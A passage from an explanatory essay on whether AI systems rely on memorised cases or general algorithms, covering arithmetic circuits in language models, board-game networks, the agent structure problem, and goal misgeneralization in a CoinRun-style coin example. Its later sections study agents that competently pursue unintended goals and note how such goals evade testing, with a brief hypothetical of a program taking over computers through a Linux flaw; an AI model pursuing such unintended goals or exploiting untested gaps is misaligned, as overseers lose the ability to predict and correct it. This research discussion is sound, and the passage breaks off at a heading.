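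Occasional slips could also cause a collapse. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the chance of a perfect solution falls very quickly. The last column below is calculated for a model that solves eight disks half the time and is equally likely to slip at every move, which works out to about one slip in 370 moves.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens, at ten per move | Chance of no slips |
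|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 in 68,000 |

The results do not fit this picture very well. Shojaee and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but made a mistake before the 50th move with 12 disks. If slips occurred at a constant rate, a mistake that early would happen only about one time in eight. Running out of space would not cause such an early mistake.

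In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and gave it the current position before each request. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of the answer was not the whole problem. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse, struggling from four disks and often getting stuck in endless loops of legal moves.

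On solvable versions of River Crossing, the same model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This puzzle has a simple solution in which one pair stays with the boat and ferries the others over, one pair at a time, in 197 crossings. The model had much more trouble with five pairs in a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. Shojaee and colleagues had suggested that models did badly on River Crossing because large examples are rare on the web. Examples with 100 pairs must be rarer still, so familiarity with the size of the puzzle does not seem to have mattered much, at least for this model.

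The models of 2025 could write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, so they knew a general algorithm for it in the ordinary sense of the words. They may have memorized the program, which is a textbook exercise, but it is still a general algorithm when a computer runs it. The models could not reliably carry out the algorithm themselves for hundreds of moves. The evidence that this was only a limit on performance is poor, because neither giving them the instructions nor giving them more room to write made much difference.

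Those models are now well behind the best. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) lists a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis among the recent achievements of language models. Such a proof fails if any step is wrong, so the collapse of 2025 was not caused by a permanent barrier to long exact reasoning, at least when a model can use a proof checker. Errors on short and easy tasks have lasted longer.

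### Repeats and close variants

Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four. The questions in each group need the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

The five best models were right on 96 to 98% of single tries. A stricter measure is the chance that a model gets all four versions right on four tries each, or 16 right answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%.

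Part of a drop like this occurs because small chances of failure compound over repeated tries. If every try had an independent 3% chance of failing, a model would succeed 16 times in a row only 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because their errors were concentrated on certain questions. On average across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half came from questions it sometimes got right.

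A model that lacked a skill altogether would tend to fail all four versions, but this was unusual. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any errors had errors on only one version, and the model got the other three right every time. This is a little like the hole in GPT-2's addition table, where the network could do one sum but not a neighbouring one.

However, different models tended to fail on the same version. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three together. The models come from three companies and are unlikely to have all had the same gap in what they had memorised. Something about that version probably made it harder. In 16% of the failures that the researchers analysed, for example, the error involved an object that was partly hidden or overlapped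 another. Inconsistency across versions is therefore weak evidence that a model stores separate cases.

Some errors do look like lookup. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the changed detail. Other errors look more like slips, including 132 cases in which a model went wrong while carrying out a simple procedure on text. The smallest models made 111 of these errors. In 42 of the 132 cases, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different one.

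Giving a model more time to reason separates these errors better than changing the question does, because the network's weights stay the same. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score on the strict measure for mathematical and algorithmic tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%. Most of its failures on those tasks were therefore performance limits that more reasoning time removed. On visual tasks, the same change raised its score only from 66.8% to 69.9%, so most of its failures there had some other cause. Across all 18 models, about three-quarters of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception.

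These scores do not measure how often models fail on everyday questions, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Four people tried one question from each group, without tools, and were right 91% of the time. People and models found different tasks hard. In the larger set that the questions were chosen from, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and found it much easier to count objects. Each person answered each question only once, so nobody knows how many of them would have been right 16 times in a row.

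## Circuits inside large language models

The errors in these tests are hard to interpret partly because nobody saw how the models produced their answers. Researchers have studied this process for simple arithmetic, using models whose weights anyone can download. They gave the models sums to answer at once, without written working, and searched for the *circuit*, the subset of a network's parts that accounts for its behaviour on one task. Models this large have plenty of room for a table of small sums, so storage limits do not rule out lookup.

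### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and Meta's Llama 3 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They conclude that the models do arithmetic with many simple rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics", rather than with a robust algorithm or a memory of individual sums. Each rule recognizes some pattern in the numbers and raises the scores of certain answers, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total.

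Their main results are for the smaller Llama 3, which treats every whole number up to about 1,000 as a single token. To find out which parts of the model mattered for a problem such as 226 − 68, they ran the model on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and saved the output of one part. They then ran the model on 226 − 68 and replaced that part's output with the saved one. If the model's answer shifted towards 38, the sum of 21 and 17, that part mattered.

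Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and a few of them copy the two numbers and the operation to the last position. Most of the remaining computation happens in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks of neurons that process each position separately. A simple decoder could reliably extract the right answer only at the last position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

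This circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance, averaged over the four basic operations. To get this figure, Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity and measured how close the right answer came to having the highest score. But the circuit contains every MLP layer, plus six attention heads for addition and 20 for multiplication, so the 96% mainly shows that few heads matter.

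For each operation, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers, or 3,200 in all, were enough for the model to keep answering correctly. With numbers from 0 to 300, there are 90,601 possible addition problems, so the model cannot be relying on a separate neuron for each.

Plotting each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers revealed several types of rule:

| Type of rule | Example of when a neuron is active |
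|---|---|
| Range | The result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The result of a subtraction is divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | A sum ends in 64 |
| Equal numbers | Both numbers in a subtraction are the same, so the answer is 0 |
| Several results | The answer to a division is one of a few unrelated numbers |

A program sorted 91% of the 3,200 neurons into at least one type. It matched a neuron to a rule if the problems that activated the neuron most included at least 60% of those the rule covers. This standard is loose, and the program tried many rules, including overlapping ranges and remainders for 11 different divisors, so some matches may be coincidences.

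Stronger evidence comes from *ablation*, which means switching off part of a network to see which behaviour depends on it. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covers fell by 29 points on average, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. Switching off neurons from several rules that all applied to the same problem did far more damage than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training they examined.

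According to the ablation results, these neurons fall between a table entry and a shared step in an algorithm. One rule can apply to thousands of problems, as a rule for results between 150 and 180 does for 4,216 subtractions with numbers up to 300. But no single rule is essential to all the problems it covers, because other rules support the same answer.

The smaller Llama 3 gets 97% of sums in this range right, which leaves about 2,700 wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the failed problems than to the successful ones, so the failures were not due to a shortage of rules. However, those neurons together gave slightly less support to the right answer. This is a weak explanation, because a model gives a wrong answer precisely when the right one scores too low. It doesn't explain why the support is weak for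 one sum and strong for its neighbour.

### Adding on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes what looks like a single method for addition. The paper tests GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and a later version of the smaller Llama on the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. It mainly analyzes GPT-J, which got 80.5% of the sums right.

As a number increases, GPT-J's internal representation of it moves partly along a straight line and partly around four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. The position on the period-10 circle gives the number's last digit, and the position on the period-2 circle shows whether the number is odd or even.

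To check that the model uses this shape, they replaced its activity for a number with the corresponding point on the helix, which only nine values specify. This raised the right answer's score by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for restoring the original activity and 3.1 for using a polynomial with equally many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not work, so the result does not come merely from having nine adjustable values.

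The method has four steps:

1. GPT-J represents each of the two numbers as a point on the helix.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both points to the last position.
3. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the point for the sum.
4. MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that point into scores for the possible answers.

This closely resembles the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues found in their small network, but ordinary addition also needs the straight line to distinguish numbers such as 85 and 185, because all four circles return to their starting positions after 100 steps.

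GPT-J's mistakes also fit this account. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was exactly 10 too low 46% of the time and exactly 10 too high 28% of the time. If the four circles counted equally, the right answer would score 4, an answer off by 10 would score 3.81, and an answer off by 1 would score only 1.12. Forgetting to carry would also make an answer 10 too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these errors were no more common in sums that require carrying from the last digit.

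They suspect that the model performs step 3 using the trigonometric identities for adding angles, but they could not isolate that calculation.

### One mechanism or two

Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers comes from how they describe neurons. A neuron that is active for numbers ending in 4 follows a digit-pattern rule, but its activity is also a wave that repeats every ten numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to 4,587 important neurons in GPT-J, and the model kept about 75% of its performance when they replaced the real values with the fitted ones. The same neuron can therefore look like a separate heuristic when studied alone and like part of a helix when studied with the others.

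The papers also concentrate on different parts of the calculation. In GPT-J, Nikankin and colleagues analysed neurons from layer 17 upwards, and most of those layers belong to the other account's final step, which reads off the answer. Many of their rules refer to the result, such as "the result is between 150 and 180". A neuron can respond to a result only if some adding has been done. For a range, the neuron could do this itself, because neurons add up their inputs, but recognizing the last digit of a sum takes more computation. A list of rules about results therefore doesn't replace an explanation of how the model adds, and neither paper fully provides one.

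There are also real differences. In Llama, the helix for the sum explains less of the model's behaviour than in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses other methods too, and say rotation "could be one method of an ensemble". The neuron for results divisible by 8 comes from Llama, and none of the helix's four circles has a period of 8.

The two teams also tested GPT-J on different problems. It got only 23% of sums right when the numbers went up to 300 and the prompt contained only the sum. It got 80.5% right when the numbers were below 100 and the prompt included an instruction to output only a number. GPT-J's representation of numbers also changes abruptly at 100, so a method that works fairly well for two-digit numbers may not carry over to three-digit ones. The two accounts probably describe one mechanism at different levels of detail for GPT-J on small numbers, but the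 evidence for a single method in Llama is weaker.

Llama 3.1 8B seems to reuse its machinery for addition. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* examines how the model names the month six months after August. The model apparently converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The same "addition module" seems to serve several other tasks. A separate table for months would not need to produce 14, since no month has that number. This is evidence of a shared step, even if that step consists of many heuristics.

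### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic traced a similar calculation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method, introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), replaces the model's MLPs with a substitute that is easier to interpret. The substitute consists of *features*, each of which ideally responds to one recognizable thing. The researchers trace which features influence which others. Because the substitute only approximates the original, the resulting diagram may not match what the model does.

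To add 36 and 59, the model uses one path to estimate that the sum is around 92 and another to work on the final digits. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that the second path includes a feature that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and favours answers ending in 5. Other features favour answers ending in 95, and the combined result is 95.

The features for final digits are much like the 100 single-digit sums that a pupil knows by heart. The pupil also needs to carry, whereas the model uses a rough estimate instead. If that estimate is always within 4 of the true sum, the estimate and the last digit together determine every answer. For example, an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5 give 95, the only number ending in 5 that is within 4 of 92.

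Keeping the estimate that accurate is harder for larger numbers. An estimate of 92 for 95 is about 3% too low. The same percentage error would make an estimate for 950 about 30 too low, which is too far off for the last digit to correct. Estimating the sum of two ten-digit numbers to within 4 takes nearly as much work as adding them exactly. Column addition avoids this problem because each step needs only two digits and a carry.

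### Comparing quantities with units

Sometimes the rules in an ensemble are individually unreliable but together make up the correct procedure. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. The models did well when the quantities were very different and much worse when they were close.

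One way to tell whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer is to convert both to the same unit. Another is to compare the numbers and the units separately. The number 110 is about 92 times as large as 1.2, but a metre is 100 times as long as a centimetre. Since 100 is more than 92, 1.2 m is longer. In base-10 logarithms, the numbers contribute +1.96 and the units −2, for a total of −0.04. The exact sum always gives the right answer, although neither comparison is reliable alone.

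The models' preferences suggest that they combined cruder versions of these comparisons. For metric lengths in one Qwen3 model, Sasaki and colleagues could explain 82% of the variation in its preferences from only which number was larger and which unit was larger. The true difference in length explained 69%. When the lengths were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the larger number and unit explained 76% of the variation and the true difference explained 2%. A model that used only the larger number and unit would have to give the same answer when comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m as when comparing 150 cm with 1.2 m, and one of those answers would be wrong.

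They then took the part of the model's internal activity that represented the number comparison in one question and the part that represented the unit comparison in another, and inserted both into a third. The model's answer changed as expected more often than when they inserted representations of each quantity's full size. They calculated the expected answer by adding the two comparisons exactly, which is the correct rule, so this experiment supports the claim that models handle numbers and units separately, but not the claim that models combine the two inexactly.

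Sasaki and colleagues write that heuristic and exact computation may coexist within the same model, and that their methods cannot rule out exact computation. A version of Qwen3 that writes out its reasoning often converted the units explicitly, sometimes in both directions. On easy comparisons, it could simply write that one quantity was much larger.

### Whether heuristic ensembles are a third category

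If a heuristic ensemble is neither a lookup table nor an algorithm, researchers need three categories instead of two. A small example helps to see what such an ensemble can do. Suppose that four rules apply to 226 − 68, and each gives one vote to every answer that fits it:

| Rule | 148 | 150 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The result is between 140 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
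| The result is even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total votes | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The right answer, 158, is the only number with four votes. No rule stores that answer, and each applies to many other problems. But if the second rule doesn't respond, 158, 168 and 178 tie with three votes each. More rules could break the tie, which is one reason to have many that overlap.

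Unlike a lookup table, the ensemble can answer problems it hasn't stored, because rules learned from some problems apply to others. It also differs from a correct algorithm, since nothing guarantees that the right answer gets the most votes. It fails where the votes are close, so it is likely to get some sums right and very similar sums wrong.

However, partial rules can give an exact answer when combined. The sum of two numbers below 100 is between 0 and 198. Ten rules for the last digit and 20 rules for ranges of ten (0 to 9, 10 to 19 and so on) always narrow this to one answer. These 30 rules can replace a table with 10,000 entries if they all respond correctly.

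Remainders can do this without ranges. No two numbers from 0 to 198 have the same remainders when divided by 5, 6 and 7, because each combination of remainders repeats only every 210 numbers. The remainder of a sum depends only on the remainders of the numbers added, so three small tables, with 25, 36 and 49 entries, are enough to find the remainders of all 10,000 sums. Engineers have built computer hardware that adds this way, and it isn't usually described as a bag of heuristics.

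So a system that combines partial rules may still have an algorithm. The evidence against an exact algorithm in Llama is that its rules respond to only some of the problems they should cover and that about 3% of its sums are wrong. The faulty Pentium also gave wrong answers, but its division procedure and five bad table cells fully describe what it did. Nobody has found a similarly short description of how Llama adds.

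Heuristic ensembles are better understood as a range of cases between lookup tables and general algorithms, rather than as a third category. They vary in how many inputs each rule serves, how often the rules together give the right answer and how far the rules extend. Rules in the same ensemble can also differ in how far they extend. A rule about last digits works for numbers of any length, whereas a rule for results between 240 and 270 is useless for a sum of 2,400. A model with both kinds of rule might get the last digit of a long sum right and its size wrong.

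Nikankin and colleagues also caution that their conclusions may depend on how a model tokenizes numbers. People calculate digit by digit, but these models receive 226 as a single token. A model with a separate token for each digit might learn a different procedure.

### Othello and chess

Researchers have had a similar dispute about networks that play board games. In Othello, each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model's predicted moves were almost always legal, even in games from a quarter of the game tree that the researchers had excluded from training.

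*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, describes experiments on a network trained on Othello games. Researchers could decode the state of each square from the network's activity. When they changed its representation of a disc, the network suggested moves that were legal only on the altered board. This is good evidence that it uses a representation of the board instead of continuing familiar lists of moves.

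Other researchers found that the network updates this board with many narrow rules. One rule changes particular squares only when a player moves to A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Some neurons track how far the game has progressed and favour moves common at that stage. Late in the game, the network seems to rely less on its representation of the board, perhaps because simpler rules are then good enough.

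These findings are compatible, since a network can use narrow rules to maintain a representation of the whole board. Narrow rules can also define legal moves exactly. Each rule would recognize one pattern, which is an empty square followed in some direction by one to six opposing discs and then one of the player's own. An 8 × 8 board has 1,036 such patterns, and a move is legal if at least one of them starts at its square. A network that recognized all 1,036 would always judge legality correctly if its representation of the board was correct, but it would need a new set of patterns for a larger board.

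In chess, the dispute is over whether a network recognizes good moves from stored patterns or calculates what will happen next. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict how a conventional chess engine would evaluate moves. It played at grandmaster level without searching through possible continuations. Its success could suggest that a very large collection of patterns can replace calculation.

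A network that runs no search program might still look ahead internally. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues reported evidence of this in the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. A simple decoder predicted the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. Changing the activity on the squares involved in future moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of its next move.

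This shows that the network represents likely future moves and uses them. It is weaker evidence that the network compares many possible continuations, as a search program does, because a player who has seen a standard checkmate often enough knows its last move without calculating it. Whichever method the network uses, its fixed number of layers limits how far it can look ahead in one pass.

### Several mechanisms in one model

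Beckmann and Queloz argue that researchers should stop expecting one mechanism for each task. They describe a language model as a "motley mix" of stored text, shallow shortcuts and general procedures that run in parallel, mostly without central control. For example, when Claude is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, one path favours sports in general, another links Jordan to basketball, and both raise the score of the right answer.

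In Logan's race model of practice, a person's answer comes from either memory or calculation. In a language model, both can contribute to the same answer, so it may make little sense to ask which one produced it.

Some evidence for the mixed view comes from whole models instead of single tasks. Beckmann and Queloz cite work by Jack Merullo and colleagues, who separated weights that matter across many inputs from weights that matter only in particular cases. Removing the second group made the model much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a given passage. This division resembles the one between an algorithm's shared steps and a lookup table's separate entries, although the method sorts weights by how widely they matter and does not identify the procedures they carry out.

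If the mixed view is right, a general procedure found inside a model may not determine the model's answer. Researchers have identified a circuit that processes the logical form of syllogisms, whatever they are about. But models are less likely to accept a valid syllogism about apples, vegetations and institutions than one about apples and fruits, because other mechanisms respond to how plausible the statements are. The circuit would give the right answer to both, but the other mechanisms can override it on the first.

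## Arguments about what rule-like and case-like goals predict

Systems that pursue goals raise the same question as systems that add numbers. A *rule-like goal* applies one criterion in every situation, such as "get closer to the coin". A *case-like goal* is a set of separately learned responses to kinds of situation, which together may have the same effect. As with addition, the two can produce identical behaviour throughout training. Goals add a further difficulty, because behaviour in training is often consistent with several rules as well as with the set of cases.

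### A coin at the right-hand end

Suppose an agent in a video game gets a reward for reaching a coin, and in training the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Researchers have run a version of this experiment with a game called CoinRun. One agent might find the coin on the screen and move towards it. Another might ignore the coin and go right, jumping over obstacles. A third might have a stored response for each kind of scene, such as jumping at the pit in the cave and climbing at the castle wall, all of which happen to lead right. All three would get the full reward in training.

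In a corridor of ten squares, where the agent can only step left or right, there are 90 combinations of the agent's square and the coin's square, excluding those where the agent is already on the coin. If the coin is always on square 10 during training, only nine of these combinations occur. "Go right" is correct in all nine, but in only 45 of the 90. If the agent has a separate response to each combination, training determines nine responses and leaves 81 open, which can be filled in 2⁸¹ ways, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴.

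This affects how much an investigator can learn from a single test. Suppose the investigator puts the agent on square 5 and the coin on square 1, and the agent walks away from the coin. If the investigator already knows that the agent follows one simple rule about direction, the result is good evidence about all 45 situations with the coin on the left. If the agent instead has 81 independent responses, the result shows only one of them.

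Scenery adds another way to vary the test:

| Change after training | Seek the coin | Go right | Stored responses to scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the left-hand end, familiar scenery | Goes left and gets it | Goes right | Probably goes right |
| Coin at the right-hand end, new scenery | Gets it, if it recognizes the coin | Gets it | May stall or do something unsuitable |
| Coin at the left-hand end, new scenery | Goes left and gets it, if it recognizes the coin | Goes right | May stall or do something unsuitable |

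Moving the coin may not distinguish "go right" from stored responses, and changing the scenery may not distinguish "go right" from "seek the coin". The top row includes "probably" because the result depends on what counts as a scene. If the stored responses depend only on the ground ahead, the agent goes right as usual. If they depend on the whole screen, a coin in an unusual place makes every scene new.

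The table also assumes that the agents keep their skills in new situations. An agent that falls into an unfamiliar kind of pit has failed at jumping, which shows little about its goal. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues an unintended goal that fitted training as well as the intended one did. The agent that runs smoothly to the right-hand end and leaves the coin behind is an example, but one that stalls is not.

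### The agent structure problem

We could more easily predict what an agent will do if its behaviour revealed how it was built. The agent structure problem is the question of when behaving like an agent implies being built like one. *Agent structure problem* describes the idea as a "pre-formal conjecture" and says that Scott Garrabrant wrote a short post about it in 2019.

Behaving like an agent means steering events towards some outcome in a wide range of circumstances. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, which came out of a 2024 project involving Harwood, proposes that an agent's structure has three parts. A model of the world predicts what would happen, a planning module identifies possible actions and runs them through the model, and a representation of values selects the preferred outcome.

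John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) adds that the model and the search for plans must be real subsystems that interact with everything else only through a limited interface. A proof that a system merely behaves as if it had these subsystems does not count.

Some tasks are too easy to require a model, a planning module or values. In a maze without loops, following the left wall always leads to the exit, without a map or plan. For harder tasks, the standard counterexample is a giant lookup table, which is Blockhead with actions instead of replies. It lists what some successful agent would do after every possible sequence of observations, so it performs as well as that agent until its entries run out, but it has none of these components.

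The 2024 project's main proposal for excluding the table is to limit program length. With ten possible observations at each step, the table needs 10²⁰ rows just to choose the action after the twentieth observation, while a program that computes its actions stays the same length. If the limit is too tight, no program will perform well, so it should leave room for at least one real agent. Another proposal is to require good performance in a wider set of environments, including some for which the table has no rows.

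These limits exclude complete tables in complex environments, but they still allow short programs that aren't agents, such as the wall-follower and "go right". *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* suggests that agent structure will increase as programs run for longer, the length limit tightens and the required performance rises. But it describes this idea as too vague to be a conjecture yet, and says some programs might perform perfectly with no agent structure at all.

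One could also reply that a table this good must have come from something that plans. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Alex Flint imagined a computer set to wait 24 hours and then take over many others through an undiscovered flaw in Linux. The computer has no world model, but Eigil Rischel answered that its programmer does. This reply may save the conjecture, but it makes it much less useful for prediction, since the planner may no longer be there when the machine encounters something new.

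Flint also doubted that real planners must have separate parts. His example is an agent that samples many possible models of the world, weights each by how well it fits the evidence, and adjusts its plan a little for each one. It would eventually reach the same plan as an agent with a separate world model, though usually with more computation. It would never store a single overall model of the world for an investigator to find.

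### What competent behaviour reveals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a weaker claim, related to the conjecture, that concerns only world models. They showed that if an agent does well enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, one can infer from its choices how its environment responds to its actions.

Suppose pushing a door sometimes opens it. An investigator gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways: the door opens at most r times in n attempts, or it opens more than r times. The agent's first move commits it to one of these. A competent agent chooses the more likely one, so the investigator can estimate how often the door opens from the value of r at which the agent's choice changes.

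If P is the true probability, n the number of steps in the longest goals and δ the largest shortfall from the best possible success rate, the error of this estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a door that opens half the time, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, that is about 7.5 percentage points. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate results of its actions needs no such model.

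The theorem depends only on what the agent does, so an investigator could extract the same world model from a giant table of a competent agent's actions. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, the theorem does not show how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally. Once again, ruling out the table requires an argument about size, such as the one in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) that the table would be infeasible in any complex setting.

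The investigator in this theorem also knows the agent's goal, because the investigator set it. An investigator who didn't know the goal could explain the same behaviour with many combinations of a goal and a model of the world. For example, an agent that always goes right may be seeking the coin, with a model in which coins are always on the right, or it may be seeking the right-hand end, with an accurate model of where the coin is.

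Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves similar results for agents that do well on average, and observes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. For example, as long as the coin stays at the right-hand end of the level, nothing in training requires the agent to distinguish the two.

A generally competent agent may not be competent everywhere. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that any imperfect agent of a standard kind does arbitrarily badly on some long enough goal, compared with the best possible agent. The paper therefore certifies an agent's world model one piece at a time. The agent's behaviour reveals much less about the model outside the certified pieces.

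### Whether it matters that a system is a table

In the discussion under *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* about Harwood's bound on the size of such tables, a commenter saw little practical reason to distinguish a calculation from a well-compressed table. Harwood replied with an example of two AIs trained in the same environment, where one computes the best strategy and the other looks it up. They perform equally well there, but knowing which is which would help predict what they do in other environments.

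He reasons that people and language models can receive far more inputs than they have room to store, so a lookup table inside either would get some inputs wrong. For systems with this limit, the difference in structure between a table and a general algorithm implies a difference in behaviour, even if the two agree over a large domain.

The commenter accepted that tested inputs and possible inputs are different sets, but argued that one can usually test a black box widely enough for the difference not to matter. The commenter added that, for predicting what the box will do, knowing which algorithm it uses is almost always more important than knowing whether it uses a table or an algorithm, and that almost all real programs mix the two. Harwood said this sounded fair and that he saw no substantive disagreement.

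The coin example supports the commenter's point about the value of knowing the specific algorithm. Learning that the agent is not a table rules out the stored scenes, but both "seek the coin" and "go right" remain possible, and they send the agent in opposite directions when the coin moves to the left. Learning that the agent is a table does not reveal what it will do in a new scene either. Harwood had assumed that a table would return an error or some other wrong answer, but another commenter asked about a program that returns to the first row after reaching the last. With 1,000 stored scenes, scene 1,001 would get the response meant for scene 1, and the agent would keep moving.

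Harwood's argument is stronger where testing every input is impossible. A researcher can test all 90 situations in the ten-square corridor, but not every input to a language model. How far the model's test results can be trusted therefore depends on whether it processes untested inputs with the same steps as tested ones.

### Whether training favours general search

If training tends to produce a general procedure for making plans, a trained agent is more likely to have a rule-like goal for that procedure to work on. Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any problem from a wide range and returns a plan that solves it. The process need not try whole plans one by one. For example, a program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle works out routes to places in between. It can decide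 which places to try by temporarily ignoring some constraints, such as the layout of the roads, and using straight-line distance.

Wentworth mainly argues that training favours compact programs. A program that needs fewer of a network's weights leaves more of them free to vary, so more settings of the network produce it. When tasks are varied, one general procedure is more compact than many special ones. For example, a list of routes from each of 1,000 towns to every other has 999,000 entries, but a search procedure could generate all of them from a map with 2,000 roads.

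He adds that search is recursive. Finding a way to Seattle involves finding a way to Sacramento, so a procedure that accepts any destination is more useful than one with Seattle built in. Thane Ruthenis commented that agents in the real world often face problems they cannot have memorized, which creates direct pressure towards generality if failure is fatal.

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) had argued the opposite. Program length doesn't measure running time, and the shortest programs are often impractically slow. He suggests that the shortest sorting program probably shuffles the list until it is in order, which for ten items takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. A network can do only a fixed amount of computation, perhaps 50 steps in sequence, and whatever it uses for search is not available for anything else. Vendrov also thinks training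 favours small weights rather than short programs. He expects the result to be less like search and perhaps more like "a diffuse bundle of heuristics".

*orthogonality is expensive* makes a related case for specialization. A specialized network can produce an action in a single pass and doesn't have to learn anything irrelevant to its reward, whereas full generality takes too many resources to be practical.

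The two sides also use "search" differently. Vendrov means evaluating many candidates and returning the best, so he says a person who weighs a few dozen options is not doing much searching. Wentworth treats people as a leading example of general search.

Wentworth's post changed Vendrov's mind considerably, mostly by showing that general methods exist for finding useful shortcuts. But Vendrov still rejected the argument from compactness. If it were right, he said, researchers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but they had managed a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a factor of two already seemed large, and that favouring small weights might be roughly equivalent to favouring simplicity.

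The grokking experiments give some support to Vendrov's doubts about program length, since networks memorized some operations that a very short program can compute and never generalized on them. His assumption about computing budgets fits current models less well. He thought the argument from recursion applied only to networks that run the same weights repeatedly, which excluded transformers. Today's reasoning models are mostly transformers, but they read back what they write, so they can do far more than 50 steps in sequence. Vendrov also allowed that training might produce search in tasks without shortcuts, such as randomly generated mazes.

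Even if Wentworth is right, his argument is about how an agent plans, not which goal it pursues. A search procedure that accepts any destination works just as well for the right-hand end of the level as for the coin.

### Wrong rules and harmful cases

An agent can have a rule-like goal without having learned the intended rule. "Go right" is as much a rule as "seek the coin", just as quus is as much a general algorithm as plus. "Go right" is also the shorter program, because it doesn't have to find the coin. A preference for short programs therefore favours the wrong goal here, although it counts against quus. Good planning can make matters worse, since an agent that plans well will get to the wrong place even through scenery it has never seen.

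An agent with case-like goals can still do harm, even if it isn't really trying to achieve anything. A chess endgame table has no goals and makes no plans, yet a program that reads its moves from one will win every winning position it covers, however well its opponent plays. In the discussion under Wentworth's post on agent structure, Flint gives the example of a virus, which can make a whole population cough without having a model of anything. Vendrov suspects that, at a given level of capability, search is more likely to go catastrophically wrong than other processes, but a footnote to his post adds that either could be lethal with enough capability.

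Case-like goals can also be harder to check. If the agent in the ten-square corridor has 81 independent responses that training did not determine, an investigator could find 80 of them harmless and still know nothing about the last one. The harm from a missed response depends on the setting. An agent that stalls in unfamiliar scenery does no damage in a video game, but a car that did the same on a motorway might kill someone.

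## Training experiments on learned goals

### CoinRun

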